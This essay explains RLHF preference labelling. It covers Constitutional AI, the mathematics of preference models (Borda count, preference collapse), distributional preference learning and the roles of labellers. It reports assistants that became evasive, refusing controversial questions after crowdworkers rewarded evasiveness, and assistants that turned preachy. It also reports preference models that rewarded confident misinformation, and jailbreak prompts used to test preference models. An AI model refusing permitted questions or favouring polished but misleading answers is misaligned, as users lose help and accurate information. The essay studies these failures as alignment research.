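Even without a definition, someone has to choose the question labellers answer, and that choice can change what the assistant learns. To collect labels on harm, Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to provoke the model into bad behaviour and then pick the more harmful of two responses. The assistant trained on these labels often refused to discuss controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up from the same company, explains that crowdworkers had rewarded evasiveness. That is understandable, because answering "I can't answer that" does very little harm.

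In the follow-up, the researchers told crowdworkers to prefer a response that explained its objections over an evasive one if both were equally harmless. The measured difference in harmlessness between assistants trained only to be helpful and those trained to be both helpful and harmless became much smaller. The researchers think the new instructions caused this, although they had also switched to a different company's workers. Developers who use comparisons therefore don't have to define harmlessness completely, but they still have to decide whether a refusal counts as a good answer.

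### From a few comparisons to many answers

The robots' preference model had to score far more behaviour than people could watch. Christiano and colleagues collected feedback on less than 1% of the robots' and game-playing agents' interactions with their environments, and this was enough for them to learn most of the tasks tried. The researchers could also teach behaviour that the original task didn't reward. In a racing game, they trained a car to keep level with other cars, although the game gives points for passing them.

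Language tasks need more data. Bai and colleagues had about 96,000 helpfulness comparisons before they began collecting labels on answers from RLHF-trained assistants. Each doubling of the data raised their preference models' accuracy on new pairs by roughly the same amount.

Bai and colleagues found a limit to this generalisation. Preference models trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and the reverse was also true. If a user asks how to rob a bank, a model that has learned to reward answers for giving people what they ask for will prefer the answer that explains how. Training on both kinds of label largely solved the problem. Developers don't have to define each quality, but they need labels that cover all the qualities they care about.

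### Would good examples work as well?

Besides writing rules or collecting preference labels, developers can train a model to imitate good answers, as they do in supervised fine-tuning. Like preference labels, this doesn't require them to define the goal. Askell and colleagues tested when preference modelling does better than imitation, using nine tasks and models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

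The tasks were divided into two types: ranked tasks, where answers can be better or worse by degrees, and binary tasks, where an answer is either right or wrong.

| Task | Type | What the model has to pick out |
|---|---|---|
| Learn to Summarize | Ranked | The summary that trained workers ranked higher |
| HellaSwag | Ranked | The most sensible continuation of a described event |
| Utilitarianism | Ranked | The more pleasant of two scenarios |
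| Code Correctness | Binary | Python code that passes its tests |
| Lambada | Binary | The correct completion of a passage |
| Commonsense Morality, Justice, Deontology and Virtue | Binary | The correct verdict on an action, a statement or a character trait |

For imitation, they trained a model only on the better answer in each pair and then ranked new answers by how probable the model found them. For preference modelling, they trained a preference model on the same pairs. Preference modelling did much better on the three ranked tasks, and its advantage tended to grow with the size of the model. On the six binary tasks there was little difference. (They left out the largest model on the coding task because generating the samples would have taken too much computing power.)

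Askell and colleagues find it fairly intuitive that preference labels can teach a model more than imitation when the examples vary in quality. If summaries range from terrible to excellent, a developer who relies on imitation must either train on only the very best, which leaves little data, or include mediocre ones and teach the model to be mediocre. A comparison between two mediocre summaries is still useful to a preference model because it shows which one is better.

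The result supports using comparisons for qualities that come in degrees, which surely include helpfulness, but it doesn't show that preference labels work best for vague concepts. A quality can come in degrees and still be precise, as height is. Whether an action is morally acceptable is a very vague question, but it counts as a binary task here because the dataset contains only two verdicts, and preference modelling had no clear advantage on it.

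Another reason for caution is that the line between binary and ranked tasks can be unclear, as Askell and colleagues acknowledge. Passing a test is binary, but the quality of code is a matter of degree. With only three ranked tasks, moving one to the other group could change the overall result. Their models had also seen a great deal of Python before the experiment, which made imitation unusually strong on the coding task. They suggest this is one reason why similar work on maths problems, with far less data, found a larger benefit from training a model to judge answers. They also measured how well models choose between answers, but not how good an assistant becomes after training on the scores.

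Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper, later played down the practical advantage of RLHF. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he wrote that imitation "works nearly as well" and that he had seen only modest differences between OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and its successor, text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF. Some commenters disagreed. One pointed to the erratic behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which he believed had been trained without RLHF, but others thought Microsoft had trained it badly.

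The comparison between the two OpenAI models weakens the argument less than it first appears to. According to another comment, which cites OpenAI's documentation, text-davinci-002 learned by imitating the model outputs that human reviewers had rated highest. If so, both models depended on people recognising good answers, but their training used those judgments differently.

### Why honesty is different

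The researchers who championed preference labels for helpfulness expected them to work better for some goals than for others. Askell and colleagues thought honesty "more objective" than their other criteria, so they proposed using search, in addition to calibration training, to make answers more accurate. Bai and colleagues chose not to focus on honesty because they believed that techniques other than pure human feedback might be more efficient and effective for it. They point out that many sources of truth don't depend on human judgment.

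Anthropic's larger models improved on a test of truthfulness, although the researchers didn't expect crowdworkers to do much fact-checking. On a separate set of test comparisons, however, their preference model made three confident mistakes. Each time, it rated a thorough, sophisticated-sounding answer with misleading information above an admission of ignorance. In the worst case, the polished answer was a description of the American electoral college that gave the wrong number of electors. The researchers had written that answer themselves, so it may have differed from anything in the training data.

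Accuracy is different partly because two premises of the argument from vagueness fail. The boiling point of ethanol has a definite value, so a rule that marks 78°C as correct and 50°C as wrong doesn't impose an artificial line. And a labeller who doesn't know the boiling point can't recognise the better answer by reading it.

Some objective questions have no known answer to check against. Whether two new drugs interact is a matter of fact even if nobody has tested them together. One of the problems Christiano most wanted researchers to work on was how to train models to give more correct answers in cases like this, where people can't easily judge the results and there is no other source of feedback.

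### Written principles for vague goals

Constitutional AI is the most serious challenge to the claim that vague goals call for human labels. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues replaced all their human labels for harmlessness with 16 written principles. One principle is to choose what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to say. It can be this vague because a language model interprets it.

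The method has two stages:

- An assistant trained only to be helpful answers prompts designed to provoke harmful behaviour. It then criticises its answer in light of a principle and rewrites it, several times over. The researchers train a new model on the rewritten answers.
- The new model writes two answers to each prompt, and a second language model judges which one better fits a randomly chosen principle. These judgments become the labels for a preference model, and training continues as in ordinary RLHF.

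The researchers used about 183,000 comparisons judged by an AI for harmlessness and kept about 135,000 judged by humans for helpfulness. Crowdworkers rated the resulting assistant less harmful than similarly helpful assistants trained on human harm labels, and it was almost never evasive.

This comparison doesn't clearly show that principles work better than labels, because the older human labels came from workers who had rewarded evasiveness, while the final judges were told to penalise it. An assistant trained on human labels collected under the new instructions might have done better than the one in the comparison. The researchers expected that principles could replace labels for helpfulness, but left testing this for later work.

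Even so, the result weakens the second premise considerably. A written rule has to draw artificial lines only if the person or model applying it can't handle vague words. A developer who wants less evasive answers can also edit a written principle and generate new labels, without hiring people to compare thousands of answers again. And outsiders can read the principles, whereas nobody can work out what standard tens of thousands of labels imply by reading them.

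Constitutional AI does less to weaken the rest of the argument, because it still relies on comparisons and a preference model still generalises from them. It also depends on human judgment at several points. Researchers chose the principles, in what they describe as a fairly ad hoc way, and wrote examples to show the model how to apply them. The model's understanding of "ethical" comes largely from text that people wrote. Crowdworkers then judged whether the result was good.

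People also sometimes had to notice problems that the principles didn't cover. With too much training, the assistant became preachy and added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to provocative prompts. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help. They recognised a bad answer before they found words for the problem, as we would expect from the first premise.

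In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) tried an even vaguer rule, roughly "do what's best for humanity". They trained a 175-billion-parameter preference model on AI judgments based on this rule and compared it with one trained on principles against five specific traits, such as a stated desire for power. The general model was nearly as good at discouraging these traits, and it detected ordinary harmful content better than a preference model trained on human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. Crowdworkers rated an assistant trained with the general rule almost as harmless as one trained on more specific principles about harm, although both assistants still learned helpfulness from human labels.

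Detailed principles gave finer control over particular harms. Kundu and colleagues also recognise a serious drawback of the short principle: it leaves important moral questions to an AI model whose reasoning is hard to inspect. "What's best for humanity" has an enormous number of borderline cases, and with a rule this short, the model decides most of them.

Developers have since written much longer guidance, such as Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec. Both combine some firm rules with general guidance that calls for interpretation. Developers can settle more cases in advance with a long document, but they still have to decide what it should say, and they will usually do that by looking at examples and asking which answer seems better.

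Rubrics, which became a common source of rewards in 2025 and 2026, instead break a vague goal into small checks. For the tenant with broken heating, a rubric might award points for telling her to report the fault in writing, explaining what the landlord has to repair, and including a letter she can send tonight. A model can check each item more reliably than it can judge whether the whole answer is helpful. The hard part is then choosing the items and deciding how many points each is worth. If the letter earns three points and the explanation earns two, an answer with only the letter scores higher than one with only the explanation. Whoever sets the points is making the comparison that labellers found hard, and that decision applies to every answer the rubric scores.

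## What does a preference model learn from vague labels?

A rubric at least shows how many points someone decided a letter was worth. A preference model also scores the letter and the explanation on a single scale, but it learns those scores by fitting them to labellers' choices. When labellers disagree, the fitting combines their choices by a specific rule, even if no developer picked that rule.

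### One score gap for two kinds of disagreement

Suppose 60% of labels favour the letter and 40% favour the explanation. Write $g$ for the letter's lead in score and $\sigma(g) = 1/(1+e^{-g})$ for the predicted chance that a labeller picks it. The average loss per label is

$$-0.6\log\sigma(g)-0.4\log(1-\sigma(g))$$

The slope of this expression is $\sigma(g)-0.6$, so the loss is lowest when the predicted chance equals the observed share, which happens at $g=\ln(0.6/0.4)\approx 0.41$.

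Very different groups of labellers could produce this gap. Every labeller might pick the letter six times out of ten, or 60% of them might always pick it and the other 40% never. The loss depends only on the overall shares, so the gap is 0.41 in both cases, and collecting more labels of the same kind only makes the estimate more precise.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys research that treats preference training as a form of voting. It reports that if each person makes only one comparison, no method can distinguish an indifferent population from one evenly split between strong opposing preferences. Under fairly mild assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out the mix of preferences. For example, waverers asked to compare the letter and the explanation twice would contradict themselves 48% of the time.

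The gap between two answers' scores is still informative if it correctly predicts how often people prefer each answer. Bai and colleagues checked this on new comparisons. Their helpfulness model's predicted probabilities closely matched how often crowdworkers chose the higher-scoring answer, while a model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness was slightly underconfident.

### How a third answer changes the ranking

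Now suppose the tenant's question has a long answer A, a short answer B and a medium one C. Of the labellers, 60% rank them A, C, B, and 40% rank them C, B, A. If labellers compare every pair equally often, we can add up the share of comparisons that each answer wins:

- C wins 0.4 against A and 1.0 against B, a total of 1.4.
- A wins 0.6 against C and 0.6 against B, a total of 1.2.
- B wins 0.4 against A and nothing against C, a total of 0.4.

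With B's score set to zero, the best-fitting scores are 1.55 for C (the medium answer) and 1.24 for A (the long answer). The preference model therefore ranks the medium answer first, although 60% of labellers prefer the long answer to both of the others. The shares it predicts are wrong for all three pairs, because no set of scores can reproduce the actual shares.

| Comparison | Labellers who agree | Fitted prediction |
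|---|---|---|
| A is better than C | 60% | 42% |
| A is better than B | 60% | 78% |
| C is better than B | 100% | 82% |

The predictions do get each answer's total wins right. For instance, A's predicted wins are 0.42 and 0.78, which add up to 1.2. This always happens at the best fit, because otherwise raising or lowering an answer's score would reduce the loss. An answer with a higher score has more predicted wins, so the scores rank answers by their total wins. Voting theorists call this ranking rule the Borda count. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that this rule can pass over an option that would beat every other one head to head, as it does in this example.

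Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved the result for labels with hidden context, meaning anything that affects a label but isn't part of the preference model's input. Hidden context includes the labeller's identity, her reading of the instructions and any random lapse of judgment. Their proof assumes conditions that no real project meets exactly: unlimited labels, pairs drawn uniformly at random from a fixed set of answers, and a model that can give each answer any score.

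Developers rarely sample pairs uniformly, because the language model that generates the answers writes some kinds more often than others. Halpern and colleagues give a version of the theorem in which an answer's rank depends more on how it compares with common answers than with rare ones. For the tenant's three answers, this version implies that C outranks A only if more than a fifth of the sampled answers are short. If the model writes fewer short answers than that, the same labellers would produce the opposite ranking. One proposed correction gives less weight to answers with many near-duplicates, but someone then has to define how similar two answers must be to count as near-duplicates.

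Real preference models also use the same weights to score every answer, so training can't adjust one score independently of the others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, because of this, a simple model can give the lower score to an answer that every labeller prefers in some constructed cases. The proof doesn't establish how often this happens in practice.

Many projects collect several labels per pair and keep only the majority's choice. In our example, this would turn both 60:40 splits into unanimous wins for A, and the model would rank the long answer first. So a seemingly routine data-cleaning step can determine whether the assistant learns to write long or medium answers.

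Either result is defensible. The medium answer is nobody's last choice, while 40% of labellers like the long one least. Halpern and colleagues say the Borda count tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable, and its critics object that this rewards blandness. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count also gives labellers a reason to misreport. If the 60% claimed to prefer the short answer to the medium one, the totals would be 1.2 for the long answer, 1.0 for the short and 0.8 for the medium, so their favourite, the long answer, would win.

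### How training magnifies a small lead

The policy can favour the majority's choice much more strongly than the labellers did. If the letter and the explanation start out equally likely and are the only possible answers, the best policy under the usual training objective favours the letter over the explanation by odds of $(0.6/0.4)^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta=1$, the odds are still 60:40. With $\beta=0.1$, they are about 58 to 1, so the assistant writes the letter 98% of the time. In the example with three answers, it would write the medium answer 95% of the time, the long one 5%, and the short one almost never.

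Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme form of this "preference collapse". They show that when preferences are split 51:49, training on the score alone, with no penalty for departing from the starting model, makes the assistant give the majority's answer every time. With a penalty of $\beta=0.1$ and equal starting probabilities, the split would be about 60:40. They stress that the distortion remains even if the preference model represents people's preferences perfectly, so collecting better labels doesn't remove it.

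Sharpening does little harm in a truly borderline case. If the letter and the explanation are equally good, the tenant loses nothing by getting the letter. The main drawback is less variety, which matters more to someone who asks for ten poems than to someone who asks once about her heating.

Favouring the majority answer more strongly than the labellers do can even help if their split comes from mistakes. Suppose the letter is better, but many labellers are skimming and only 60% pick it. An assistant that writes the letter 98% of the time then does better than one that matches the labellers and writes it 60% of the time. Similarly, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every answer, then under mild conditions the fitted scores rank answers by their average value to people.

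The harm comes when people firmly disagree. If 40% of tenants would rather understand their position than send a letter, they now almost always get the answer they like less. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions assistant whose customers mostly come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Omitting it saves the majority a little reading but could leave a poorer student unable to afford college. If labellers prefer the answer without the grant 80% of the time, then with $\beta=0.1$ and equal starting probabilities, the assistant would mention it about once in a million answers.

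Comparisons don't show how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even with unlimited comparisons, no algorithm can always recover the average value of answers. In the grant example, though, the assistant could ask about the family's income. Once the reply is in the conversation, income is no longer hidden context, and a preference model can learn to score the two situations differently.

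Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the usual penalty with a term that rewards variety, so that the best policy gives answers in the same proportions as the preference model predicts. In tests on two small language models, this reduced a measure of the mismatch with the preference model by 29% and 41%, but that measure doesn't show how well the answers match people's preferences. Copying the proportions is also a poor goal when some labels are mistakes, because the assistant would reproduce the mistakes too.

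### What developers lose by dropping ties

Suppose 100 labellers compare the letter with the explanation. 60 of them rate the two as equally good, 24 prefer the letter, and 16 prefer the explanation. If the developer discards the ties, the split is 60:40, and an assistant trained at $\beta=0.1$ writes the letter 98% of the time. If each tie instead counts as half a vote for each answer, the split is 54:46, the score gap falls from 0.41 to 0.16, and the assistant writes the letter 83% of the time.

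Bai and colleagues left out the weakest preferences and used no ties, so their good calibration result describes pairs on which a crowdworker had a fairly clear view. The model had to extrapolate its scores for closer pairs from what it had learned from other pairs.

There is a reasonable case for leaving close calls out. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) did not let labellers call two answers equally good, to discourage fence-sitting and make people look closely at small differences. They averaged the three most similar labels for each pair, then removed pairs where even those three were far apart (10%) and pairs whose average rounded to zero (22%), because they worried that such pairs would add noise to training.

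This filtering raised agreement from 0.49 to 0.88, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But it did so largely by deleting disagreement, so the higher figure is weak evidence of how clear the original choices were. A preference model trained on the 6,766 pairs left in the training set gets no examples of two answers that people consider about equally good.

Keeping the strength of preferences did help. When Wang and colleagues counted a "much better" label three times as heavily as a "slightly better" one, accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of preference models, rose from 91.5% to 92.7%. Requiring a wider score gap for stronger preferences didn't improve accuracy overall. RewardBench doesn't test how models handle close calls, though, since every pair in it has a designated winner.

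Even a tie label doesn't fully capture a hard choice. It pushes the two scores together, as if the answers were equally good, but the small-improvement argument suggests that they may not be.

### Choices that go round in a circle

Sometimes the labels don't form a ranking. Suppose a third of labellers rank three answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Each labeller is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. A single labeller can also produce a cycle if she attends to tone in one comparison and detail in another.

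All three answers have the same total number of wins, so a preference model gives them equal scores and predicts a 50:50 split on every pair. Labellers have clear majority preferences, but the scores are the same as if the labellers had none.

Nash learning from human feedback avoids this by using a preference model that compares two answers and predicts which one people would choose, instead of scoring each answer separately. Developers then treat training as a game between policies and look for the policy whose answers win as often as possible against its toughest opponent. In the circular case, that policy gives each of the three answers a third of the time.

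Halpern and colleagues report a theoretical result in favour of Nash learning. They judge a policy by its worst case, which is how far people's average satisfaction could fall short of the best possible, given what the labels reveal. With one comparison per labeller, no method has a substantially better worst case than Nash learning. When labellers' choices closely follow how satisfied they are, the worst case for Nash learning is at most about half as bad as for always giving the answer with the highest Borda count.

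However, Nash learning doesn't protect minorities. In the earlier example with long, medium and short answers, the long answer beats each of the others 60:40, so a model trained by Nash learning without a penalty would write the long answer every time, even though 40% of labellers like it least.

### Predicting how far people disagree

A preference model can predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this distributional preference learning. In one version, the model outputs an average and a spread, and training adjusts both to make the observed choices more probable. A wide spread is a sign that hidden context affects how people judge the answer.

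The researchers tested the idea with preference models trained on Anthropic's labels for helpfulness and harm. The training data didn't show which question each labeller had answered. The researchers then used jailbreaks, prompts written to trick an assistant into harmful behaviour, and checked how often each model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

| Preference model | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
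|---|---|---|
| Single score, helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score, all labels | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution, all labels, average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution, all labels, cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious score is the level that the model predicts an answer will exceed 99% of the time, so a response that is very helpful by one standard and terrible by another scores badly. The benefit came from using the spread to avoid answers that might be harmful, not from predicting a distribution by itself. This is sensible for jailbreaks, but it could make an assistant too cautious about any topic that divides people.

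*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested preference models on two datasets with several labels per pair. Labellers clearly disagreed on 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other, most often over length. Single-score models trained on every label did not give these pairs smaller score gaps than pairs on which people agreed, although in theory they should. When one divided pair was compared with one agreed pair, the models' score gaps correctly identified the divided pair between 40% and 49% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing.

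This is hard to reconcile with the good calibration Bai and colleagues found, although they used different data and had removed the closest comparisons. Distributional models were better at identifying pairs people disagreed on, scoring 55% to 65%. The best version of the average-and-spread model predicted which answer people preferred as accurately as an ordinary preference model did. It also learned from ties and from the strength of each preference, which the earlier version had ignored. On one dataset, the earlier version was only 53% accurate, compared with 66% for the new one, so keeping ties may account for some of the improvement.

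A detector that scores 65% is still weak, and Zhang and colleagues left training an assistant with these models to future work. A wide spread also doesn't show whether individual labellers were inconsistent or groups firmly disagreed, because Siththaranjan and colleagues count a labeller's random errors as hidden context.

A related approach trains an AI judge to report what share of people would prefer an answer. If the true share is 60% and the judge reports $q$, a squared-error penalty averages $0.6(1-q)^2+0.4q^2$, which is smallest at $q=0.6$. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) proves in general that rewards of this kind make the true share the best report. The proof concerns an ideal judge, but a real one has to estimate the share from the text. Ordinary AI judges seem poor at this. One that Zhang and colleagues tested picked a winner in 74% of the pairs people disagreed on and 73% of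 the pairs they agreed on.

### Giving different people different scores

Some preference models give each answer several scores. Wang and colleagues trained one on separate ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. It scored 92.4% on RewardBench, slightly below the 93.0% of a similar model trained on helpfulness alone. Separate ratings make it easier to see why an answer scores well. But training a policy still requires a single number, so a developer has to decide how much each quality counts.

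Other models separate people instead of qualities. *MiCRo* (2025) combines several Bradley–Terry models, one for each hidden group of labellers, with weights that depend on the prompt. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a preference model that learns a few basic scores and combines them using different weights for each person. Once the model has learned the basic scores, a few comparisons are enough to estimate a new person's weights.

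A model that scored answers separately for each group could perfectly represent how each ranks the long, medium and short answers, with A, C, B for the 60% and C, B, A for the 40%. The assistant must still choose what to write. Halpern and colleagues list options such as showing more than one answer, following the user's stated preference, or varying the answer at random. They warn that fitting answers closely to each user could narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe.

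When a prompt is ambiguous, asking the user what she wants is often simpler, but common evaluations may discourage it. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on such prompts, an AI judge gave an average of 6.9 out of 10 to responses that asked for clarification and 8.5 to responses that covered several interpretations.

### Training labellers to a common standard

Developers can also try to change the labels instead of the model. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) had people compare short clips of a vehicle moving around a grid. The vehicle lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin and gained 50 for reaching its goal. The vehicle might collect more points in one clip but make better decisions in the other, so people could reasonably disagree about which clip was better.

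People trained to judge by one of these standards made choices that closely matched it. Rewording the question also helped in some settings. But in a follow-up, people who had to apply their training to a new kind of task showed no sign of following one of the standards, possibly because the procedure had tired them.

The experiment used clips rather than written answers, so the result may not carry over to chat assistants. If it does, labellers who move between poems, code and tenancy questions may need separate training for each, which is a practical problem. A common standard also doesn't resolve disagreement among users. Labellers who have learned to favour letters will agree with one another, but 40% of tenants may still want the explanation.

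## When does a label settle what is good, and when is it only evidence?

A tenant's judgment settles whether a joke about landlords amused her, but not whether an assistant told her the right dose of a painkiller, since she may be sure the dose is right and still be wrong.

One way to tell whether a label settles what is good is to ask whether everyone concerned could judge carefully and still be mistaken. If so, the label is only fallible evidence of a separate fact, since a dose may be poisonous even if every labeller thinks it is safe. Otherwise, the judgment of the right people is the standard. For example, if every reader honestly finds a joke funny, nothing else could show that it failed to amuse them.

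Even on matters of taste, a label is often only evidence, because the labeller is not the user. If a labeller finds a joke funny, that settles whether it amuses her, but it is only evidence about whether it will amuse a user she has never met. A varied sample of readers can make that evidence quite good. Asking more people about a drug dose doesn't help in the same way if none of them knows any pharmacology.

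### Three roles for labellers

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that labellers can have. In the extension model, they apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider, and the designers can overrule any label they disagree with. In the evidence model, labels give designers a reason to believe something about the world, such as what the right dose is, or about a community, such as whether it finds a word offensive.

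In the authority model, labellers' judgments count because of who the labellers are. A random or representative group acts as a "mini-legislature", and designers have a reason to follow its decisions, even those they disagree with. Coyne doesn't think a single labeller has this authority, and the designers probably have to consent to the group having it.

The role affects how developers should run a labelling project:

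| Role | Whom to choose | What to ask | How to combine labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | "Which best fits company policy?" | Usually as a single verdict |
| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | "Given what you know, is this true?" | Usually as a single verdict |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know those views well | "Would most people find this offensive?" | As the share on each side |
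| Authority | A random, representative sample | "Should the system be able to say this?" | By whatever rule is fair, perhaps majority rule |

Agreement between labellers is a sensible check on quality when they are all trying to match the designers' judgments or the facts, but a poor one when they represent a public that disagrees, because removing the dissenters would remove some of the views the project set out to collect.

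Coyne finds all three models in published work. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning their language model to their own preferences as researchers, and they chose labellers partly for agreeing with them, which fits the extension model. Bai and colleagues let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" for themselves, hoping to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd, and Coyne reads this as an example of the evidence model. His examples of the authority model include jury learning, which lets a developer decide which groups' labels count and in what proportion.

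Mixing the models can cause three kinds of failure:

- Self-defeat occurs when parts of a project work against each other, as when developers recruit labellers to represent a community and then drop those who disagree with the designers.
- Fragmentation occurs when the instructions don't say whose standard to apply. Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". A labeller could take this to mean by company policy, by her own standards or by her community's.
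- Misattribution occurs when a company's public account of its labelling doesn't match what it does. If it presents labellers as independent experts or public representatives but keeps control itself, it may seem less responsible for the results than it is.

Coyne suggests that fragmentation may partly explain why labellers so often disagree, but he doesn't test this.

Some combinations make sense. People have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because jurors are chosen at random. If designers want only the truth about doses, the way to extend their judgment is to hire people who know about doses. But labellers can't both extend the designers' judgment and have authority of their own, because selecting them for agreement with the designers destroys the independence that gives them authority.

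Coyne recommends a different model for each type of question. He would mostly leave an assistant's tone to its designers, ask the community what is offensive, and treat labels on medication doses as evidence about facts. He argues that designers are no better than labellers at judging doses, but since ordinary crowdworkers are no better than designers, by his own criteria the developer needs pharmacists as labellers.

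His example for authority is whether an assistant should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. A representative panel may have a good claim to decide whether the assistant should answer, but it can't decide who won.

### What a preference model can learn

The standard training loss is the same whether the labels settle what is good or are only evidence of it. At best, a preference model learns the probability that these labellers, with their knowledge and the time they had, prefer one answer to another. That probability may be strong evidence about doses if the labellers are pharmacists with reference books, but very weak evidence if they are crowdworkers in a hurry.

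Suppose two answers about a painkiller are identical except that one says to take it every four hours and the other every six. If labellers can't tell which is right and choose evenly, the scores that best fit their choices are equal, so training favours neither answer. A property that doesn't affect labellers' choices gets no direct training signal. It can still change indirectly, for example if labellers prefer answers that quote the packet and those answers are right more often.

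Training also discourages properties that labellers dislike. Suppose 60% of labellers prefer an answer without the sentence "I'm not certain of this dose, so check the packet." Training with a weak penalty can turn that 60:40 split into an assistant that almost never includes the warning, even though it may be the most useful sentence in the answer.

Most scores reflect a mixture of things that matter and things that don't. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) represents this with a simple formula:

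$$r = \alpha q + (1-\alpha)s$$

Here $q$ is how acceptable the answer really is, $s$ is some irrelevant feature that labellers reward, and $\alpha$ is the weight on real acceptability. Take a plain answer with $q=0.9$ and $s=0$, and a confident-sounding one with $q=0.5$ and $s=1$. If $\alpha$ is 0.6, the plain answer scores 0.54 and the confident one 0.70. With $\beta=0.1$, an assistant that starts by giving each answer half the time will end up giving the confident one 83% of the time. Average acceptability falls from 0.70 to 0.57, even though acceptability has more weight in the score than confidence does.

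Labels also depend on what labellers believe will happen next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. A labeller who thinks the car will drive perfectly prefers the cliff road. If she is wrong, training on her label could send the car over the edge, which she never wanted. The paper also reports a study in which changing people's beliefs about an agent's abilities changed their preferences.

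A label on the letter to the landlord depends on beliefs in the same way. A labeller may prefer a threatening letter because she enjoys threats or because she thinks landlords respond to them, and her label doesn't show which. If she learned that threats usually delay repairs, only the second reason would disappear.

### Independent and shared mistakes

When labels are evidence, the value of collecting more of them depends on how often labellers are wrong and whether their mistakes are independent. Suppose each labeller has a 60% chance of picking the correct dose, and each makes mistakes independently of the others. A majority vote then becomes very reliable as the group grows. If each has only a 40% chance, a larger group makes the majority less likely to be right.

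| Number of labellers | Majority correct if each is right 60% of the time | Majority correct if each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

The improvement in the middle column is an example of Condorcet's jury theorem, which Coyne cites as a reason to combine labels about facts into a single verdict. The theorem applies only if the labellers' mistakes are independent. If all 101 labellers hold the same false belief about the painkiller, the majority is wrong, and adding a thousand more who share it won't help.

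An average accuracy of 60% can hide this problem. Suppose each labeller is right 70% of the time on four-fifths of the questions, but only 20% of the time on the rest because of a common misconception. Each labeller is still right 60% of the time overall, but a majority vote of 101 labellers gets only about 80% of the questions right, rather than the 98% it would get if they were 60% accurate on every question. The vote is almost always wrong on the questions affected by the misconception.

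Agreement rates can make labellers who share a misconception look better than labellers whose mistakes are purely independent. In this example, two labellers who share the misconception would agree on 60% of questions, compared with 52% for two who make independent mistakes. A developer who chose the project with higher agreement would therefore keep the one with the shared error.

Preference models often learn from only one label per pair, so they combine evidence from similar pairs instead of relying on a vote on each one. Independent mistakes in different directions tend to cancel out over thousands of pairs, but the model can learn a mistake that many labelers share and apply it to new answers.

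*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) introduces the subject with the Linda problem, a famous example of a shared mistake. Participants read that Linda is 31, outspoken and bright, and that she cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They decide whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second option, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

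### What labellers can see

Developers can place targets on a scale according to how much a labeller could find out about them:

| What the labeller can do | Example | What she needs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge by reading | Is this letter polite? | The answer itself |
| Judge with checking | Does this law apply to the tenant? Is this dose right? | Time and a reliable source, or expert knowledge |
| Not see it in the answer | Does the model represent this claim as true? | Evidence from outside the answer |

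A target's place on the scale depends on the labeller. A pharmacist may spot a wrong dose at a glance, while a crowdworker would have to look up the right dose. Neither could look up an interaction between two drugs that nobody has tested together. Calibration is hard to see because a labeller can't tell, even by studying a single answer at length, whether claims of 80% confidence like the one it makes are right 80% of the time.

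Some matters of fact are easy to label. Anyone can see that 7 + 5 = 13 is wrong, so labels on simple sums are excellent evidence. Labels become weak evidence when labellers can't see the relevant fact and don't check it. Matters of taste can be hard to label too. A tenant may be the only authority on whether she will be glad next month that she sent an angry letter, but she can't know that today.

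A label can settle some parts of helpfulness but is only evidence about others. *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?* (Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues, 2024) points out that helpfulness is relative to users' needs and goals. If the tenant wants a letter rather than a legal explanation, that is largely for her to decide. But she also needs the letter to get the heating repaired, and she can be wrong about whether it will. She might love a letter that relies on a law that doesn't apply to her.

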